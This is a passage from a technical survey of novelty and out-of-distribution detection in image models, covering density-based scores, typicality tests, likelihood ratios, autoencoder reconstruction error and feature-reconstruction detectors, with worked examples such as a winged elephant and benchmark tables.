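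It is harder to say what the idle directions respond to, since training didn't shape them to represent wings or any other object. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that adversarial pictures, which are ordinary pictures with tiny deliberate pixel changes, also spread out more than normal in the low-variance directions, though a person would see nothing new in them. The poor near-OOD results in SwinV2-B also suggest that these directions don't respond specifically to new objects. The residual is positive evidence, but often of an unusual texture or image style, and the benchmarks in this section don't test whether it responds to a novel part on a familiar object.

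The example also assumed that only elephants were known. Suppose the network had trained on equal numbers of elephants and birds, and that the wing feature had a variance of 3.75 among birds. The shared covariance would average the variances of the two classes, giving the wing feature a variance of 2. The winged elephant's squared distance would drop from 36 to 9/2 = 4.5, and the detector would accept it. The residual would drop to zero, because wings would now belong to the main subspace. Training on birds gives the network the feature it needs to detect wings, but also makes the detector treat wings as normal variation in every class.

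A distance therefore solves the problem only if it accounts for what is normal for elephants in particular, which qualifies Dietterich's 2024 conclusion that detecting novelty requires distances or a model of which features occur together. A separate covariance matrix for each class would account for this, but each matrix needs more than 500,000 numbers in a network with 1,024 features, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 pictures per class. Müller and Hein note that attempts to fit richer mixtures of Gaussians to existing ImageNet networks have so far failed.

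## Can probability density detect novelty?

Mahalanobis distance summarises the known data with a few bell curves. A deep generative model can learn a far more detailed description, the probability density $p(x)$ of whole pictures, without using class labels. A detector can then flag any picture with low $p(x)$, as Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) reports that Bishop's model learned four classes and detected a fifth, though each input had only 16 numbers.

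Density modeling seems to avoid the Familiarity Hypothesis entirely. A classifier can discard whatever its labels don't require, but every pixel affects the probability that a density model assigns to an image. If an image shows an elephant with wings, a model trained on thousands of wingless elephants should give the wing pixels a low probability. This doesn't require any class feature to respond weakly, so the method passes the narrow test.

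### How a model supplies a likelihood

The density that a model assigns to a given picture is the picture's *likelihood*. Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, predict the $D$ pixel values one at a time, each from the ones before it, and add up the logarithms:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

A normalising flow, such as Glow, instead passes the picture through an invertible function $f$ that turns pictures into something like Gaussian noise. The function stretches some regions of space and squeezes others, so the formula needs a correction for the change in volume:

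$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Both kinds of model give exact likelihoods. Variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short code and decode it again, give only a lower bound. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, and their training loss also gives a bound. But Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, describe how to do better by replacing the random noising process with a deterministic flow that has velocity $v$ and ends in Gaussian noise at time 1:

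$$\log p_0(x(0)) = \log p_1(x(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v(x(t), t)\, dt$$

The integral adds up how much the flow expands or contracts space along the way, much as the determinant does for Glow. A computer can approximate the integral very accurately.

### House numbers that look more probable than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed likelihoods for the house numbers in SVHN. They reported *bits per dimension*, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each picture has $D = 3{,}072$ pixel values, so the average log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits per picture higher for the house numbers.

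The whole distribution of house numbers had shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few outliers didn't cause this. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder had the same problem, as did Glow when it was trained on small pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Neither stopping the training early nor averaging five models helped. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

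Several explanations have some support. The average CIFAR-10 picture and the average house number are nearly the same, but house numbers vary less around that average. If $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances of the novel and known data, and both have mean $x_0$, then the difference in average log-likelihood is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\right]$$

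When the log density curves downwards around the mean, data with less spread has a higher likelihood. For example, a standard Gaussian gives data with a variance of 0.25 an average log density 0.375 nats higher than it gives its own samples (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Over 3,072 independent dimensions, the difference is 1,152 nats. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that for flows that change volume equally everywhere, the approximation gives house numbers a higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters. Reducing a picture's contrast also raised its likelihood, and single-colour pictures had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

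Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the problem to image complexity. When they simplified random noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, its likelihood rose. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed file size across 12 data sets was stronger than −0.9. File size alone would therefore have detected anomalies about as accurately as the generative model.

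Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed background statistics. In the clothing experiment, the likelihood correlated with the share of black pixels at 0.85, and pixel-by-pixel maps showed that most of the likelihood came from the empty background. In bacterial DNA, similarly, the likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C. These accounts overlap, because plain backgrounds are simple, easy to predict from neighbouring pixels and low in variance.

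The model's design may also contribute. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that normalising flows favour local correlations between pixels over the content of a picture. But this can't be the whole explanation, since other types of model fail in the same way. Ding and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

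It is also possible that the models are wrong, since CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers and the true density there might be practically zero. Hyunsun Choi and colleagues proposed training several models and subtracting the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean, which penalises pictures whose likelihoods vary between models. Morningstar and colleagues tried this with five Glow models and got an AUROC of only 0.143 on the house numbers. Models that share a bias towards simple pictures are unlikely to give them very different likelihoods.

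### High density without any samples

Even a correct density can be high where the data almost never occur. A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has the log density

$$\log p(x) = -\frac d2\log 2\pi - \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}$$

In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, the squared norm of a sample is usually close to 1,000, so the log density at the origin is about 500 nats higher than at a typical sample. Yet samples lie about 31.6 from the origin, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and the closest of a million samples would probably still be about 28 away. This is because density is probability per unit of volume, and there is hardly any volume near the origin compared with the shell where samples lie.

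The region that contains nearly all the samples is the *typical set*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers resemble the origin in this example, because a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like them despite their high likelihood. Their test flags a batch of $M$ pictures if the average log-likelihood is unusual in either direction:

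$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \varepsilon$$

Here $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training set, and resampled batches of held-out known pictures determine $\varepsilon$. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number pictures and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of known batches. But it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 novel pictures from CIFAR-100. A detector that needs many novel pictures at once is also of little use to a car that encounters a single hoverboard.

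Typicality depends on which property we measure, and the data don't determine which property matters for novelty. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the origin has a very atypical norm. But Li and colleagues point out that the average of its coordinates is typical, since that average is close to 0 for nearly all samples. Conversely, a point with every coordinate equal to 1 has the usual norm of 31.6, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations too high.

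Morningstar and colleagues responded by measuring several properties. Their method, the *density of states estimator*, computes statistics $T_1,\dots,T_J$ of each training picture, fits a one-dimensional density $q_j$ to each, and scores a new picture by

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log q_j(T_j(x))$$

Density of states estimation scores how common each of a model's statistics is in the training data, and a low total score signals an anomaly. For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, the log-density of the transformed picture and the volume correction. Suppose the two terms are usually 10 and 20, and a novel picture gives 20 and 10. The log-likelihood is 30 in both cases, so a typicality test on it misses the difference, even though each term is unusual. The terms offset each other in this way when Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. The typicality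 test detected CIFAR-10 pictures with an AUROC of 0.634, compared with 0.861 for density of states estimation.

The same detector reached 0.945 on mirror images of the faces, which most people would consider ordinary. So it responds to regularities in how the photographs were framed or processed, as well as to what they show.

### Dividing by a second model

Another way to remove the influence of simple backgrounds is to compare two models. Ren and colleagues train a background model $p_0$ on copies of the training pictures in which they have replaced a random share of the pixel values, usually 10% to 20%. This damages the objects but keeps the overall statistics. The score is

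$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

and a low value signals an anomaly. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels, leaving the parts of the picture on which the model of intact pictures does better. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, AUROC on the house numbers rose from 0.095 to 0.931. However, the method has settings to choose, and Ren and colleagues chose them with the help of greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures as sample anomalies. On bacterial DNA the improvement was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755.

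Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor in place of the background model. If $L(x)$ is the compressed size and $\ell(x) = \log_2 p(x)$, both in bits per dimension, then the score is

$$S(x) = -\ell(x) - L(x)$$

where a high value signals an anomaly. A compressor implicitly assigns higher probabilities to pictures that it can store in fewer bits, so this too is a likelihood ratio. Suppose a known picture costs the trained model 3.5 bits and the compressor 4.5, while a plain novel picture costs them 2.4 and 2. The novel picture has the higher likelihood, but its score is 0.4, compared with −1 for the known one. The trained model is better than the compressor only on the sort of picture it learned from.

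Goodier and Campbell (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihood bounds of diffusion models, and then extended this kind of correction to these models in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*.

The table compares AUROCs for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. The last two rows come from Serrà and colleagues, and the others from Morningstar and colleagues.

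| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.064 | 0.520 |
| Five models, penalised for disagreement | 0.143 | 0.532 |
| Typicality, one picture at a time | 0.870 | 0.548 |
| Likelihood ratio with a background model | 0.064 | 0.520 |
| Density of states | 0.973 | 0.569 |
| Likelihood (Serrà and colleagues' model) | 0.083 | 0.582 |
| Complexity correction | 0.950 | 0.736 |

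The background model didn't help at all with Glow. Morningstar and colleagues speculate that it may suit autoregressive models better, because their likelihoods split into contributions from individual pixels.

Most of the repairs solve the house-number problem but do little for CIFAR-100, whose novel classes appear in the same kind of photograph as the known ones. The complexity correction seems to do better, scoring 0.736 on CIFAR-100 with Glow, but part of that score must come from the difference between pictures that the model trained on and pictures that it didn't. Serrà and colleagues compared novel pictures with the CIFAR-10 training set, and by that measure the CIFAR-10 test set itself scored 0.618, when it should have scored 0.5. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, the CIFAR-100 score was only 0.535.

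### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would remain even if a model estimated the density perfectly, because density depends on how we choose to record the data. If $y = g(x)$ is another way of recording the same picture, with $g$ invertible, then

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial x}{\partial y}\right|$$

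Suppose we measure the brightness $x$ of a scene, and its density is $e^{-x}$. A brightness of 0.25 then has a density of 0.78 and a brightness of 2 has a density of 0.14, so the brighter scene looks more anomalous. If we record $y = \log x$ instead, the densities become $x e^{-x}$, or 0.19 and 0.27, and the darker scene looks more anomalous, even though we haven't changed the scenes or how often they occur.

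The ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$ from Bayes' rule doesn't have this problem, because the same determinant multiplies the top and bottom and cancels. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio also catches the most novelties possible at every rate of false alarms. A detector that uses only $p(x)$ still implicitly assumes a distribution of novelties. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that low density is the best possible score if novelties are spread uniformly over the space. A distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates usually isn't in another, so the choice of coordinates determines which distribution of novelties the detector assumes.

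Novelties distributed uniformly in pixel space are random noise, like the static on an old television. Hardly anyone expects to encounter this kind of novelty, but likelihood is excellent at detecting it. The models trained on CIFAR-10 by Serrà and colleagues and by Morningstar and colleagues all reached an AUROC of 1.000 on such noise without any correction.

Li and colleagues' two bell curves show how far a good density can be from a good detector. The known data follow $N(0,1)$ and the novel data $N(2,1)$, and we model the known data by $N(\mu,1)$. A known value $X$ and a novel value $Y$ are in the right order if $Y$ is further from $\mu$, which happens when $(Y-X)(Y+X-2\mu) > 0$. Since $Y-X$ and $Y+X$ are independent, the AUROC is

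$$\Phi(\sqrt2)\,\Phi\big(\sqrt2(1-\mu)\big) + \big[1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\big]\big[1-\Phi\big(\sqrt2(1-\mu)\big)\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The correct model, with $\mu = 0$, gives 0.855. A wrong one with $\mu = -1$ gives 0.919, and as $\mu$ moves further left the value approaches 0.921, the best that any score can achieve. But a model with $\mu = 1$, which fits the known data exactly as badly as $\mu = -1$, gives 0.5.

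### Better models, worse detectors

Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in real models. They fitted the Gaussians used in Mahalanobis distance to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the fit to the known data steadily worsened, but detection of the novel classes in ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also trained RealNVP normalising flows of various sizes on celebrities' faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows that fitted the faces worst were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point a better fit lowered the AUROC.

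The third experiment used the Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator that was trained on ImageNet and works on compressed images. With its diffusion loss as the anomaly score, it detected iNaturalist's wild species reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. This is weaker evidence about density itself because the loss only approximates a bound on the likelihood, but it does show that a model can generate excellent images and still detect anomalies poorly.

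A density can also be too detailed for detecting novelty. Li and colleagues imagine known data with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the pictures show dogs and the breeds within each species are equally common, each dog breed makes up 1/2,000 of the data and each cat breed 1/20. A model that captures the frequency of every breed would rate any dog as 100 times more anomalous than any cat. To find other animals, we would want to model a coarser representation in which all dogs are treated the same.

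### Density of learned features

Features from a trained encoder are one such representation, and they also provide new coordinates. Ding and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to features from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and house numbers now tended to have lower likelihoods than the known pictures. Järve and colleagues did the same with a different diffusion model and tested it on CIFAR-100, where the repairs in pixel space had helped little. It reached an AUROC of 0.869, and 0.731 when they swapped the two data sets.

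This is a large improvement over pixels, but much of it comes from the classifier that supplied the features. In Pasarkar and Dieng's tests on the same pairs of data sets, max softmax, which is the classifier's own top probability, had reached 0.872 and 0.785. A careful density estimate did no better, although it was meant to improve on this kind of score.

Besides classifier features, Ding and colleagues used features from three encoders trained without labels, with ImageNet as the known data. MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. DINO learns to give different views of a picture similar representations, and DINOv2 is its successor, trained on 142 million pictures. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four collections of novel pictures.

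| Encoder | Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |

Changing the encoder made a difference of up to 0.29, compared with less than 0.03 for changing the score. With MAE, the likelihood was worse than guessing on iNaturalist, at 0.414. MAE is trained to predict pixels, so its features may retain some of the problems of pixel space. The similar scores within each row also support a remark by Järve and colleagues that many distance methods are implicitly rough density estimates. The diffusion model needs little compute. It trained in about 12 minutes on one graphics card and scored 1,500 pictures a second.

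Ding and colleagues could improve detection further by giving the diffusion model the classifier's predicted class, but this brings back the dependence on labels. Research from 2026 focuses instead on better features. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that scaling up pretrained representations removes the need for labels and fine-tuning. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines several encoders, since nobody knows in advance which one will register the novelty. It converts each likelihood into a p-value, the share of known pictures with a likelihood at least as low, and takes the smallest, so a single encoder with a suitable feature can be enough to flag a picture as novel.

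Adding encoders also increases the chance of a false alarm. If five independent encoders each flagged 5% of known pictures, together they would flag about 23%. To keep the total at 5%, each would have to flag only about 1%. The method sets one joint threshold on held-out known pictures to limit false alarms, but this makes a weak signal in a single encoder easier to miss.

### Wings, walls and a second animal

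In pixel space, the log-likelihood is a sum over the whole picture, so giving an elephant wings does lower it. Suppose the wings cover 300 pixel values and lower the log-likelihood by 2 bits each, or 600 bits in total. If the elephant stands in front of clear sky instead of dense foliage, and this raises the log-likelihood of 1,500 other values by 1 bit each, the picture ends up 900 bits above one of an ordinary elephant in the forest. A smooth wall in front of half the elephant would also raise the likelihood, so the detector would correctly accept the half-hidden elephant, but only because the wall is plain. It might reject the same elephant behind a heavily patterned wall.

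A novel animal beside a familiar elephant adds its own improbable pixels to the sum, so it affects the score even where a detector that keeps only the best match for each feature would miss it. But the background can still outweigh those pixels. A likelihood ratio should help with both the wings and the second animal because it cancels much of the background. It also comes closer to the broad reading of the question, because pixels that the general model predicts better than the model of known pictures are positive evidence of novelty. The poor results on CIFAR-100 suggest that this evidence is usually weak when the alternative is only a compressor or a model of damaged pictures.

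A density fitted to features can solve a problem from the previous section that Mahalanobis distance could not. When the network was trained on both elephants and birds, the shared covariance made wings normal for every class. A flexible density can learn that wings occur with beaks and not with trunks. The winged elephant's squared distance from the average elephant is then 36 again, so its density is lower than the average elephant's by a factor of $e^{18}$, or about 66 million. Birds add almost nothing to the density there because they have no trunks. Dietterich called for this kind of model, which learns which features occur together. It can also accept half-hidden elephants if the training data include enough of them.

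However, the density depends only on the encoder's features, so it misses the winged elephant if there is no wing feature. It also misses a wingless novel animal beside an ordinary elephant, because the elephant's activations of (3, 3, 2, 0) are the most probable ones for an elephant.

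## Can failed reconstruction reveal novelty?

The density models in the previous section score a picture by its probability. Another approach is to give a model of normal data a task and look for pictures on which it fails. Dietterich calls this "anomaly detection through failure". The usual task is to compress a picture and rebuild it. A model trained only on ordinary elephants should reproduce a winged elephant's trunk well and its wings badly. The difference between the picture and the rebuilt version, called the *reconstruction error*, should be largest at the wings.

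The method dates back to an early self-driving van. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau (1992) used a small network to convert a camera image of 30 × 32 pixels into a steering direction. The network learned from several hundred images taken during about three minutes of human driving. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs to reproduce the image from the same hidden units. With far fewer hidden units than pixels, the network could encode only the features that appeared often in training, such as road edges and lane markers. The reconstruction error was $1 - \rho(I, R)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the image $I$ and its reconstruction $R$.

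On a quarter-mile drive from a one-lane path to a two-lane street, the reconstruction error and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92. The van drove more slowly when the reconstruction was poor. It could also run several networks, each trained for a different kind of road, and steer with the one that reconstructed the image best. Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations, neither of which applies to a large modern network trained on varied photographs.

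### Wide and narrow bottlenecks

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns only to reproduce its input. An encoder $E$ compresses the picture into a short code, a decoder $D$ rebuilds the picture from the code, and the anomaly score is

$$A(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

Garrepalli expected this training to preserve more information than a classifier's does, because an autoencoder must keep whatever it needs to rebuild the picture.

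Another advantage of the score is that it uses the original picture as well as the code. If the encoder has no wing feature, a winged elephant and an ordinary one get the same code, so the decoder produces the same wingless elephant for both. That reconstruction matches the ordinary elephant but not the winged one, so the score detects the wings that the max logit missed for lack of a wing feature.

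It is hard to decide how much information the code should be allowed to hold. A *bottleneck* that is too wide lets the network copy any picture, including an anomalous one, while one that is too narrow loses details that vary among normal pictures, so harmless variation looks anomalous. Dietterich warns that without careful control of the bottleneck and the decoder, the network learns to be a general-purpose image compressor, and he adds in his slides that "[v]ery few people can get this to work".

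Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, demonstrated both failures. They trained networks on sharp photographs and tested whether reconstruction error could identify degraded ones. They measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where a gain of 10 means a tenth of the mean squared error. An ordinary autoencoder scored 63.0 decibels on clean pictures and 62.7 on the most blurred ones. Because it copied everything almost perfectly, its error barely distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones, and its AUROC averaged only 0.568 across seven blur tests.

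A variational autoencoder, which limits the information in the code more strictly, scored 27.6 decibels on clean pictures and 37.0 on the most blurred ones. Its error was about nine times smaller on these anomalies because it lost the fine detail in normal photographs, which the blurred ones lacked. Its average AUROC on blur was 0.133, far worse than guessing. Density models fail in much the same way when they assign a higher likelihood to plain images of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

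### Anomalies that autoencoders rebuild

In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) studied how autoencoders can rebuild anomalies too well. The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which, when optimally trained, projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance. Its error is the squared residual, so, as with the subspace methods, an input inside the main subspace has no error, however far it lies from the training data. For example, if all normal data lie on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (3, 3), the network only has to record a position along the diagonal. It rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, while (2, 3) becomes (2.5, 2.5) and has a small error.

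Networks with ReLU units can behave in the same way. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no units left to switch on or off, so the network is linear from there outwards. Bouman and Heskes found such regions in simple two-dimensional data, then looked for them in an autoencoder trained on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. Its bottleneck held only two numbers, so it could not reconstruct an image well simply by copying it. They decoded points from this two-dimensional space and found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of only 0.014. The real digit with the lowest error scored 8.47, about 600 times higher.

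That image came from a deliberate search, so it shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common. The failure also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. In some runs, the regions of good reconstruction disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after another. If only normal data is available, a network can seem to work well until it encounters an anomaly it can reconstruct. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for such regions before relying on a network.

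Yamaç and colleagues found a natural example with the same three digits. Their autoencoder rebuilt an 8 badly, as it should, but rebuilt a 1 well. They suggest that a network that can draw several kinds of normal object may also be able to combine their parts into objects of none of those kinds. Narrowing the bottleneck did not help, since the AUROC was 0.893 with nine numbers but 0.866 with two, presumably because two numbers were too few to describe the normal digits.

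### Making reconstruction fail on anomalies

One remedy is to give the decoder a class label along with the code, as C2AE (2019) does, using a trained classifier as the encoder. According to Garrepalli, the decoder should reconstruct known inputs with a small error and unknown inputs with a large one. Training includes no unknown inputs, so wrong labels stand in for them. For example, the decoder learns to rebuild an elephant from its code and the label "elephant", but to produce a different picture when the same code comes with the label "bird". At test time, the detector tries every label and keeps the smallest error. This should help with a winged elephant even if the training data include birds, because no single label goes with both a trunk and wings.

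Another remedy restricts the code to mixtures of stored examples. In MemAE, also from 2019, the encoder's output serves only to look up entries in a memory of normal codes $m_1, \dots, m_N$:

$$\hat z = \sum_i w_i m_i$$

The weights $w_i$ are larger for entries that resemble the encoder's output, and the method sets most of the small ones to zero. The decoder receives $\hat z$, so it always works from entries learned from normal data. Bouman and Heskes object that this severely reduces the network's ability to rebuild normal data and complicates training. The method also still allows mixtures of entries. Yamaç and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, with one class known and the other nine novel, and MemAE had an average AUROC of only 0.585, about the same as a variational autoencoder's 0.583.

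*Denoising* changes the task from copying to repair. The network receives a damaged picture $\tilde x$ and must output the clean original $x$, so copying no longer works. Yamaç and colleagues found that this alone barely improved on an ordinary autoencoder for the digits. They therefore added a penalty for outputs that stay too close to the damaged input:

$$d(\hat x, x) + \max\big(0,\ \alpha\, d(\tilde x, x) - d(\hat x, \tilde x)\big)$$

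Here $\hat x$ is the output, $d$ is a distance and $\alpha$ sets how far the output must move away from the damage. On the digits, AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.897. A second autoencoder, trained the same way on the codes of the first, raised it to 0.909, and encouraging sparse codes raised it to 0.928. The second autoencoder caught many of the 1s by turning them into something like a 7.

The penalty helped much more with damaged photographs. AUROC rose from 0.440 to 0.946 for rain and from 0.295 to 0.967 for underwater pictures, although the damage used in training included neither. These anomalies change how a scene looks, whereas those in CIFAR-10 are new classes of object, and there the full method reached 0.717. Yamaç and colleagues used validation data containing anomalies to choose which stage of training to keep, so even this figure may be optimistic for someone without such data.

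Diffusion models can do the repair with noise. We add noise $\varepsilon$ to the picture,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

then let the model remove it step by step, and compare the result with the original. This uses the model's output directly and doesn't need its likelihood. A model trained on wingless elephants should fill in the noisy regions with something normal, but the outcome depends on the amount of noise. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, the picture keeps 95% of its contrast, so the wings are still visible and the model will probably restore them. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.1$, it keeps 32% under heavy noise, and the model may draw a normal elephant in a different pose, which differs from the original even if nothing was wrong with it. The noise level has taken over the role of the bottleneck's width.

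*Inpainting* removes part of the input. The detector covers one region at a time, and the model fills in each gap from its surroundings. If a region contains the wings, the model can't copy them because they aren't in its input. But many normal regions are also hard to predict. If a known scene has a bird on an elephant's back and the detector covers the bird, the model will probably fill the gap with bare skin, causing a large error. Masking can also make it harder to rebuild normal pictures. When Yamaç and colleagues added masking to their ordinary digit autoencoder, its AUROC fell from 0.893 to 0.881.

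### Rebuilding features instead of pixels

A pixel error treats a slightly misplaced edge as seriously as a real defect. Many recent methods instead rebuild the features of a network that has already trained on a large and varied collection of pictures. In *student–teacher* methods, this pretrained network is the teacher and stays fixed. A student learns to predict the teacher's features, but only on normal pictures. At each location $p$ in a new picture, the anomaly score is the mismatch

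$$A_p(x) = 1 - \cos\big(T_p(x), S_p(x)\big)$$

where $T_p$ and $S_p$ are the teacher's and student's features there. The teacher may respond strongly to a scratch because it has seen many textures, while the student has never had to predict that response. In reverse distillation, or RD4AD, the student receives a compressed version of the teacher's features instead of the picture, which makes it a decoder.

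This loses part of the advantage of comparing pixels. If the teacher's features are identical with and without the wings, the student has no new features to predict incorrectly. A broadly trained teacher is less likely to have such gaps than a classifier trained on a few classes, but the detector again depends on the teacher's representation.

Students can also generalise too well. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Dinomaly*, argue that this happens when one model has to handle many kinds of product, because the variety teaches the decoder to rebuild patterns it has never met. Their method, Dinomaly, rebuilds the features of DINOv2. A small network combines features from eight middle layers, and a decoder with eight layers of its own rebuilds them. Three design choices make copying harder:

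- Dropout randomly switches off units in the bottleneck during training, so the decoder must learn to restore normal features from damaged ones.
- The decoder uses *linear attention*, which spreads its weight across the whole picture. Ordinary attention can concentrate on the exact location it is rebuilding and copy what it finds there.
- The decoder has to match the combined features of a group of layers, not each layer separately, and locations that it already rebuilds well have less influence on training. This leaves it more freedom to differ from the encoder on unfamiliar input.

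The main tests come from factory inspection. MVTec AD covers 15 kinds of product and material, with 3,629 flawless pictures for training and 467 flawless and 1,258 defective ones for testing. VisA covers 12 kinds of object, with 8,659 pictures for training and 2,162 for testing. Real-IAD is much larger and covers 30 kinds of object. The table shows AUROCs for whole pictures when one model handles every category in a data set. The figures for the first three methods come from *Dinomaly*. Those for Dinomaly2, an extended version of Dinomaly, come from *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

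| Method | What it rebuilds with | MVTec AD | VisA | Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD4AD | Student–teacher | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.824 |
| DiAD | Diffusion model | 0.972 | 0.868 | 0.756 |
| Dinomaly | Transformer decoder | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.893 |
| Dinomaly2 | Transformer decoder | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.921 |

Dinomaly2 also addresses the problem raised by the elephant example, that training on birds can make wings look normal everywhere. Guo and colleagues note that the same features may be normal in one context and anomalous in another. A vision transformer produces one extra vector, the class token, that summarises the whole picture, and Dinomaly2 subtracts it from the features at every location. Suppose a patch of wing has features (0, 3), the summary of a bird picture is (0, 2) and the summary of an elephant picture is (3, 0). After subtraction, the wing becomes (0, 1) on the bird but (−3,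 3) on the elephant, so a decoder that can rebuild a bird's wing may still fail on the elephant's. However, the benchmarks test this on different kinds of product, not on animals with borrowed parts.

INP-Former, another feature-rebuilding method from 2025, tests the bottleneck more cleanly. It summarises each new picture with six vectors, called prototypes, and the decoder has to rebuild the features using them. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) compared the method with a version whose decoder could use all the features. With prototypes, the AUROC was 0.996 rather than 0.982 on MVTec AD, and 0.648 rather than 0.599 on its harder successor, MVTec AD 2. Giving the decoder more information made the detector worse, as we would expect if the decoder used that information to rebuild the defects.

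The best number of prototypes depended on the data. On MVTec AD, a single prototype gave the lowest AUROC of the seven settings tested, 0.984, while six gave 0.997. On MVTec AD 2, a single prototype gave the highest AUROC, 0.658, while six gave 0.634. Liang and Osorio Rivera could not explain the reversal. Users therefore have to set the bottleneck for each application, and flawless images alone may not be enough to find the right setting.

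### Comparing patches with a memory

Detecting factory defects doesn't require reconstruction. PatchCore, from 2022, stores the pretrained features of small patches from the normal pictures in a *memory bank* $\mathcal{M}$, after removing near-duplicates. It compares every patch of a new picture with the bank and bases the picture's score on the worst match:

$$A(x) = \max_p \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert T_p(x) - m \rVert$$

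One version of nearest-neighbour distance did worse than guessing on the features of an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier. PatchCore, which also uses nearest-neighbour distance, reaches an AUROC of about 0.99 on MVTec AD.

Much of the difference comes from comparing patches. Suppose a picture has 784 patches and a scratch changes the features of four of them by 10 units. If we average the features over the picture, the change is at most 4 × 10 / 784, or about 0.05, which normal variation would easily hide. If we score the picture by its worst patch instead, the change is still 10. The pictures in MVTec AD are also very uniform, so nearly every normal patch has a close match in the bank. And the pretrained network never learned to separate these products from one another, so its training didn't push it to discard the look of a scratch.

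This advantage depends on uniform pictures. *Kaputt* (2025) presents a collection of damaged items that vary much more in type and pose than those in MVTec AD and VisA. Anomaly detectors excel on those two datasets, but none of the detectors *Kaputt* tested exceeded an AUROC of 0.570 on its collection. Some items had printed designs that looked like damage, and soft ones had harmless creases.

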